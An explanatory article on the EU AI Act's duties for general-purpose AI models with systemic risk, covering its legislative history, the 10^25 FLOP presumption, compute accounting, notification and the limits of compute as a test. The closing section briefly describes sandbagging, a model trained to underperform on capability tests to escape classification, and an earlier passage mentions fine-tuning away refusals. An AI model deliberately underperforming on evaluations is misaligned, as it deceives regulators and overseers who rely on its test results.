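# The EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk

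## What the AI Act regulates and where these rules fit

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning software used for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. A separate, shorter chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. These models can competently do many tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to the most capable of them, which the law calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Companies that make these models must look for and reduce risks of large-scale harm, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, offensive cyber capability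 and loss of control over the model.

The chapter on models was a late addition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had designed the law around a different problem.

### A product-safety law sorted by use

In October 2020 the leaders of the EU's member states asked the Commission for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI, among other things. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. It modelled the Act on EU product safety law, which sets requirements that manufacturers of products such as toys or machinery must meet before selling them, and lets authorities order unsafe products off the market. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Act's main legal basis was the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national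 rules for the sake of its single market.

The danger of an AI product depends a good deal on how people use it, so the European Commission sorted AI uses into four levels. The Act bans uses in the top level outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices, the last of which (generating non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material) becomes illegal in December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking. These are legal, but their makers have to test them rigorously, document them and make sure that a human can supervise them. Systems in the third level carry only a duty of transparency. A chatbot, for example, has to tell its users that they are talking to a machine. The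 Act imposes no duties on the lowest level, which includes spam filters, video games and most other AI.

Placing a system on this scale requires knowing what it is for. The Act calls this the "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An exam-marking tool has an intended purpose, but a large language model doesn't, because the same model can mark exams, draft a wedding speech and find bugs in code, and its developer may not know which of these customers will use it for. As Gstrein and colleagues note, general-purpose AI is by definition not limited to a specific purpose, so it is hard to assign to any one risk category.

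If legislators had regulated only the exam-marking tool and not the model, the duties would have fallen on the firm that sells the tool, which usually didn't train the model. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued during the negotiations that small firms would then have to fix flaws that were in the model from the start, and that they might sometimes be unable to. Treating every such model as high-risk because somebody might mark exams with it would have been excessive, since most uses carry little risk. Neither approach would do much about someone who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a computer network, because the list of high-risk uses mostly covers employers, schools, banks and public bodies, not lone attackers.

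### Models, systems and two kinds of risk

The final law regulates the model separately from the things people build with it. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of "downstream systems or applications". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

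An AI system, by contrast, is the product that people use. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the model was GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT was a system built on it, with a chat window and user accounts. Because ChatGPT serves many purposes, it is a "general-purpose AI system" under the Act. A company that buys access to the same model and turns it into an exam marker has also built a system, but one with a single purpose. The Act's term for such a company is "downstream provider".

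The terms *high-risk AI system* and *systemic-risk model* are also easy to confuse. A system is classed as high-risk because of its use, while a model is classed as systemic-risk because of its capabilities, before anyone knows how it will be used. CV-sorting software, for example, is high-risk even when its technology is modest. An article on the legal site Mondaq uses Claude Mythos as its example of a systemic-risk model. The American company Anthropic made Mythos and limited access to vetted partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The article compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

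Both sets of duties can apply to one product. If a recruitment firm builds its CV sorter on a systemic-risk model, the firm is responsible for the sorter, and the model's maker is still responsible for the model.

"Systemic risk" has its own definition, in Article 3(65), and it has several parts:

- The risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has to have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
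- It has to be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, from the model into the many products that companies build on it.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. To make this definition workable, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic).

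### How the chapter on models came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted its position on the Commission's proposal. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Earlier Council presidencies had already taken up general-purpose AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). But Gstrein and colleagues judge that the European Parliament's draft, adopted in June 2023, was the first to take full account of it. Parliament wanted duties for the makers of all "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

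Parliament and the Council must both agree to an EU law of this kind, and they settle their differences in three-way talks with the Commission, called trilogues. For the trilogue of 24 October 2023, Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed sorting the models into tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes three of them: transparency requirements for all foundation models, additional requirements for "very capable" ones, and a further tier for general-purpose AI. Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, and an agreement seemed close. The strict duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of which were not European.

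Support for the approach broke down quickly. At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked the Spanish presidency to withdraw it altogether. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that they worried the rules might "kill" home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, as later saying that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

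Italy then joined France and Germany in a joint paper. The three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story in the Inquirer. It isn't obvious how mandatory a rule is if companies write it for themselves.

European business was divided on this. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, listed the positions as of 1 December. Mistral complained loudly about the burden, and other model developers in the trade body DigitalEurope argued against tiers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. The split makes sense because duties placed on a model's maker benefit firms that build on other companies' models but add work for firms that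 train their own.

The centre also proposed a compromise in which every provider would disclose basic facts about its models, such as data sources, computing power and known risks, most of which it would already have on file. Stricter duties, including adversarial testing and outside audits, would apply once a model had shown significant impact on society, which regulators might measure by the number of its users or of applications built on it. The final law also has two tiers, but it ties the upper one mainly to capability, so the stricter duties can apply to a model on the day of release or earlier, rather than only after people have adopted it.

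The last round of talks began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators had settled the question of foundation models by the time they paused 22 hours later, and they closed the whole deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. The compromise would require makers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Brussels news agency Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct.

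That is right about the main point, since the duties are binding, but it understates what the other side gained. Parliament had already conceded in October that most models would face only light duties. Codes also survived in a subordinate role. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties, and providers have had such a code since July 2025. A provider that does not sign up to the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, at least until there is a formal European standard to follow.

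Gabriele Mazzini, the principal drafter of the Act inside the Commission, has blamed part of its problems on "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical essay that draws on his interview with a Zurich newspaper, says legislators added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law without adapting the old risk categories to it. This is a fair description of the structure, since the four risk levels still apply to uses and the chapter on models follows a separate logic. It is less clear that this is a defect, because general-purpose models did not fit the old categories, and a separate chapter at least avoids forcing them into one. The complaint about haste is harder to answer, because the legislators had about six months between Parliament's draft and the December deal, and they left much of the detail to later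 guidelines and codes.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

### Who is involved, and from when

The duties fall on the *provider*, the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, so they cover American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. Because the Act has its origin in product-safety law, it generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

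The *AI Office* is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Legally, any reference to the Office means the Commission. The *AI Board* consists of member state representatives who advise the Commission and help keep practice consistent across countries. The *scientific panel* has 60 independent experts who support enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *National authorities* in each member state enforce the rules for most AI systems. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the system too.

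The rules apply in stages. The table gives the main dates, most of them from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, including systemic-risk models |
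| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and exam marking |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not yet fine them for ignoring those duties. During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The AI Office can now also demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the market.

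Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. Until then, a company may have a newer model that must comply and an older one that does not have to.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the two dates for high-risk systems and left the dates for general-purpose models in place. The high-risk rules were the core of the Commission's original proposal, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models last. Because of the postponement, that chapter became enforceable sixteen months before the first of the high-risk rules begin to apply.

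## Which models come under the rules

A company that trains a model has to work out whether the Act treats it as a general-purpose model and, if so, whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Act defines both categories in general terms, and most of the numbers are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which appeared about two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The July 2025 version still appears to be current.

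### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality" but does not say how to measure it. The Commission decided that it could not precisely list the tasks such a model must perform, so it uses a rough indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

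The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes indirectly from recital 98 of the Act. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law.) It says that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission's earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that some of its original examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

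The indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the legal definition then prevails. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A chess program or a weather model is not general-purpose either, and in any case generates neither language nor pictures. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well.

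The provider must also have placed the model on the EU market. It can do this by offering a download, by selling access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by building the model into an app. The Commission considers that even internal use can count if it is essential to a service for others.

### The legal test and the presumption

Article 51, in the pre-amendment text on ai-act-law.eu, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the definitions of high-impact capabilities, systemic risk or floating-point operation.

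Article 51 requires an assessment of whether a model's capabilities at least match those of the most advanced models, using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can specify those tools in a delegated act, a legal act that changes technical parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. It had not done so when it wrote the guidelines. In the meantime, classification depends mostly on Article 51(2), under which a model is presumed to meet this test if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also change that threshold by delegated act, for instance if better algorithms or chips have made it outdated.

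A model can meet the capability test while staying below the compute threshold that triggers the presumption. Suppose a developer found a much more efficient way to train and matched the best models in the world with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the wording of Article 51, that model would already be in the class. But the Commission reads the duty to notify as arising only from the compute threshold, or from a large modification of a model that is already in the class. Nothing would therefore clearly require the developer to notify the Commission, which would probably have to find the model itself.

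### Doing the sum

For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Reading the token and predicting the next one takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

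Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. (Because Meta released the model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to make it comply.)

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only about 37 billion of them for any given token, a design called "mixture of experts". It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

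6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6.0 × 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3 would seem to have taken more computation to train than Llama. The Commission's formula uses the total parameter count, but the Commission offers it only for dense models. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. This gives the lower figure, because parameters that are idle for a given token add no operations.

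Both models are now old and are included only to illustrate the calculation. The table lists them alongside one of the small models that the European Commission used to calibrate its lower threshold. The Commission does not name that model.

| Model | Parameters in the sum | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed small language model | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose |
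| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, below the presumption |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |

A provider can also calculate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

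### What counts as training compute

The 10^25 threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute. Under recital 111, this covers compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of text), fine-tuning (further training for particular skills or behaviour) and generating synthetic data. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

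The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, counts toward a model's total unless the public can access the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and discards all but the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. If a developer starts from existing model weights (the bulk of a model's parameters) or merges several models into one, the compute that went into those earlier weights also counts.

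Several kinds of work stay out of the total:

- testing, including adversarial testing, since this only diagnoses
- failed experiments and exploratory research, where people learn something but the model gains nothing directly
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the developer copies into a smaller one, a technique called distillation

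The last of these exclusions can leave out a lot of compute. If a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then distils much of its ability into a small one, the small model's total does not include that 10^26 FLOP. But if the large model generated private training data for the small one, the compute used to generate that data counts towards the small model's total.

Providers must document their assumptions, but they may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10^25 and be over the threshold without knowing it. Many developers save time by training with shorter, less exact numbers, but each operation on them still counts as one.

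### When a provider has to notify

Article 52(1) gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the provider knows that it will, whichever is earlier. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved computing time, so a provider will usually know in advance. The Commission therefore expects the provider to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then, and the notification can reach the Commission long before there is a model to test.

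If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the model's total training compute. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, and counts any later work on it by the same provider as further development of the same model. For example, a company might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, release it, and use another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a few months later to improve its reasoning. The total would then be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to notify the Commission even if it gave the new version a different name.

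The notification contains the estimate, to two significant figures, and how the provider reached it. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

### Arguing that a model does not belong

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, in the same notification, that its model should "exceptionally" stay out of the class despite passing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

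The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider would submit benchmark results or, if training has not finished, a forecast of them. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will be able to use. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and compares the model with the best models at the time of notification. This comparison favours providers that are some way behind the leaders. A new model with the compute and abilities of Llama 3.1 405B would have a much better case in late 2026 than in 2024.

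A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. It is hard to see what would persuade the Commission, because it has ruled out the most natural argument, that the model's safeguards remove the risk. If a model contains a great deal of information about pathogens but refuses to discuss them, the Commission's view is that the risk is still there and the refusals are part of how the provider manages it. This seems to me the right reading of the Act's structure, because the duties exist to make providers build such safeguards and keep checking them.

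Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The duties apply throughout this process, so filing weak arguments does not delay them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class, and the duties run from the moment it first qualified. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

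### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can put a model in the class by its own decision, which is the main way to reach one that took less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. It has to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which in the Act as adopted in 2024 are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens
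- the amount of training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the model's inputs and outputs, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
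- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria are unrelated to a model's capabilities. Since Article 51 speaks of equivalent capabilities "or an impact", the Commission could in principle designate a mediocre model that half of Europe's companies rely on. But the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the model's provider would surely cite that definition in court. A model like DeepSeek-V3 in the year of its release would be a safer candidate for designation, with strong results, many users and a compute total below the threshold.

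After such a designation, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can first ask for a reassessment after six months and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider for the failure to notify.

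Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early October 2026, no such list or designation appears to be public. Outsiders therefore have to estimate which models qualify, which they can do only where the developer has published parameter and token counts.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

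Most European firms that work with general-purpose AI adapt a model that somebody else trained. The Act does not specify when such a firm becomes the provider of a new model. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, published by The Stack, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that firms making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission treats a firm as a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as an indicator, and the modification must take more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

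Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the one-third threshold for a modification is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which would be a large collection of company documents, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the original training compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

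If a firm cannot know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. This can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a firm that knows this can use 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, ten times as much as a firm that does not.

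A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for the modified model. A firm can also become such a provider by modifying a model outside the class, because the compute used to train the original counts toward the new total. If a firm added 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training to DeepSeek-V3, the total would be about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would apply.

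The indicator works poorly for some dangerous modifications. Fine-tuning a downloadable model to stop refusing harmful requests may take very little compute but could change the systemic risk substantially. The person who does this might count as a provider under the Commission's underlying test, but the one-third rule indicates that they would not. The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should still consider small, predictable modifications, including the removal of safeguards, in its own risk assessment.

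A company can become the provider of a model without changing it. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

### Open-source models

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties. They need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative inside it. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission reads these conditions strictly. A licence for research only does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product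 has more than a certain number of users. Charging for access to the model also rules out the exemption.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exclude systemic-risk models from the open-source exemption, and an open licence is not a ground for removing a model from the class. Legislators waived transparency duties for open developers because these developers have already published much of what the documentation would contain. But publishing a model's weights does not make it less capable of helping with a cyberattack, and anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model without the developer's knowledge.

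A model's licence does not affect the count of its training compute. An open-source developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission like any other provider, and it loses the exemptions it had below the threshold.

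## Whether training compute is the right test

The Act uses the number of training operations as a rough proxy for what a model will be able to do, and legislators knew it was rough. Under Recital 111, the FLOP threshold is a starting point that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

### Why legislators chose compute

The recital also acknowledges that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. A rule that applied only then would be too late to make a company test a dangerous model before release, but a developer knows its compute budget much earlier.

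In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) broadly defend using training compute as the test. One advantage, they argue, is that outsiders can check a compute figure from the number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing the developer's code or data. They compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware and the other on parameters and data. The estimates in each pair differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

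Compute also correlates with cost. Erben and colleagues put the price of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, which keeps most universities and small start-ups out of the class. A threshold in euros would have much the same effect, but regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments, and keep adjusting the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

The link between training compute and capability is less certain. Among 231 language models in one data set that Erben and colleagues cite, those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. Compute is more weakly linked to average scores across many practical tasks, and it does not reliably predict how well a model does any one task. This is awkward for the Act because the main dangers it addresses are quite specific, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network.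 The FLOP count gives a regulator only a general indication of whether a model can do these things.

### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that are probably below the threshold but can't be confidently ruled out. The newest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025, so the number in October 2026 is almost certainly higher.

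Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributes a count of 12 models to Epoch in April 2026, but the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gives more than 30 a few weeks later. New training runs are unlikely to explain the increase. Epoch's 33 models come from 12 developers, so somebody probably mistook a count of developers for a count of models.

Epoch's list also includes models that the Act may not cover. Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch added it, and some of the Chinese and Saudi models may never have reached the EU market. Many of the compute estimates are also imprecise. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high precision. For eight models it gives no figure, and instead judges from the model's performance and the company's wealth that training must have taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

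Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The AI Office would find it hard to plan its staffing around such a wide range.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) looks at a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The first model in Epoch's data to pass it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch's median forecast is about 30 models above this threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms.

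These forecasts cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a record. They count each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the company built on V3, count as one model. The Commission similarly treats later work by the same provider as further development of one model, so the forecasts are a fair guide to the number of notifications if most of the models reach the EU.

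### Where compute and capability come apart

Developers keep improving their algorithms and data, which lets them get the same performance from less compute. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B but outperformed it on many standard tests.

When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on several models whose compute was known, by hiding the figures and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which gives a general idea of how much compute varies among models with similar scores. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

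**Learning from a stronger model.** A developer can pass some of a large model's ability to a small one through distillation or synthetic data. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data, which raised its score from 45% to 68% and took about 2% of the compute used to train the original model. Small models like this seem less flexible than large ones across subjects, so the result shows that a small model can improve at one skill with little extra compute, but not that it can match a frontier model overall.

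Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The developer uses it to generate 100 billion tokens of private training data, which takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines' exclusion for parent models, the smaller model's total is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. However, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, a distilled model's total includes the original model's compute. On that reading, the smaller model would be far above the threshold.

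In reinforcement learning after pre-training, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The compute used for this counts towards the total, but each operation can add much more capability than one used in pre-training.

Erben and colleagues report an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went to this later stage, and they describe the improvement in reasoning as disproportionately large. By their own estimate, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP made up the other 80% of R1's total, then R1, one of the best-known reasoning models of early 2025, took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

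A model can also do better by working on a question for longer, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning or trying many answers and choosing the best. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to produce a token, so a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times that. The model's training compute is the same in both cases. Epoch does not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores, because extra computation when the model is used may have changed the usual relationship between the two.

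Erben and colleagues would leave this computation out of the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished training. They would count it when it becomes part of training, and they give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

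These effects mostly let a model below the threshold do more than its FLOP count suggests. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can still designate such a model individually. This only partly solves the problem, because the Commission first has to discover that the model is unusually capable. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which would help with public models but not with those still in training.

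### Measuring capability or reach instead

The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the study on compute in October 2025 as one of six on general-purpose models. Fifteen outside experts had worked on the collection since September 2024. The studies advise the Commission and do not represent its position.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, deal with the lower category, asking when a model is general-purpose at all. They began with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from a theory of human intelligence, and picked four groups that seemed most relevant:

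- attention and search
- comprehension and composition
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Evaluators would score a model in each group and combine the scores into one measure of generality.

Burden and colleagues leave policymakers to choose the passing score and the method of combining scores from the four groups. If a model scores 0.9 in three groups and 0.1 in the fourth, the ordinary average is 0.70, but the geometric mean is 0.52 and the harmonic mean 0.30, because these give more weight to the low score. A regulator who thinks that a general-purpose model must be competent at everything on the list would prefer the geometric or harmonic mean.

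For the systemic-risk class, Erben and colleagues discuss combining several benchmarks into a single capability score, with weights set by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. A regulator could then set the threshold at the score of a chosen reference model. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, would base classification on both capability and safety benchmarks.

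Benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, which are the Act's main concern, but they have serious drawbacks as a legal trigger. Nobody can run them before the model exists. Scores change with the wording of the prompt, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full abilities. A provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk classification could also train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A training run that occupied thousands of chips for months is much harder to hide. Benchmarks therefore seem more useful for checking models that the compute threshold has already identified, or for finding strong models below it, than for replacing it.

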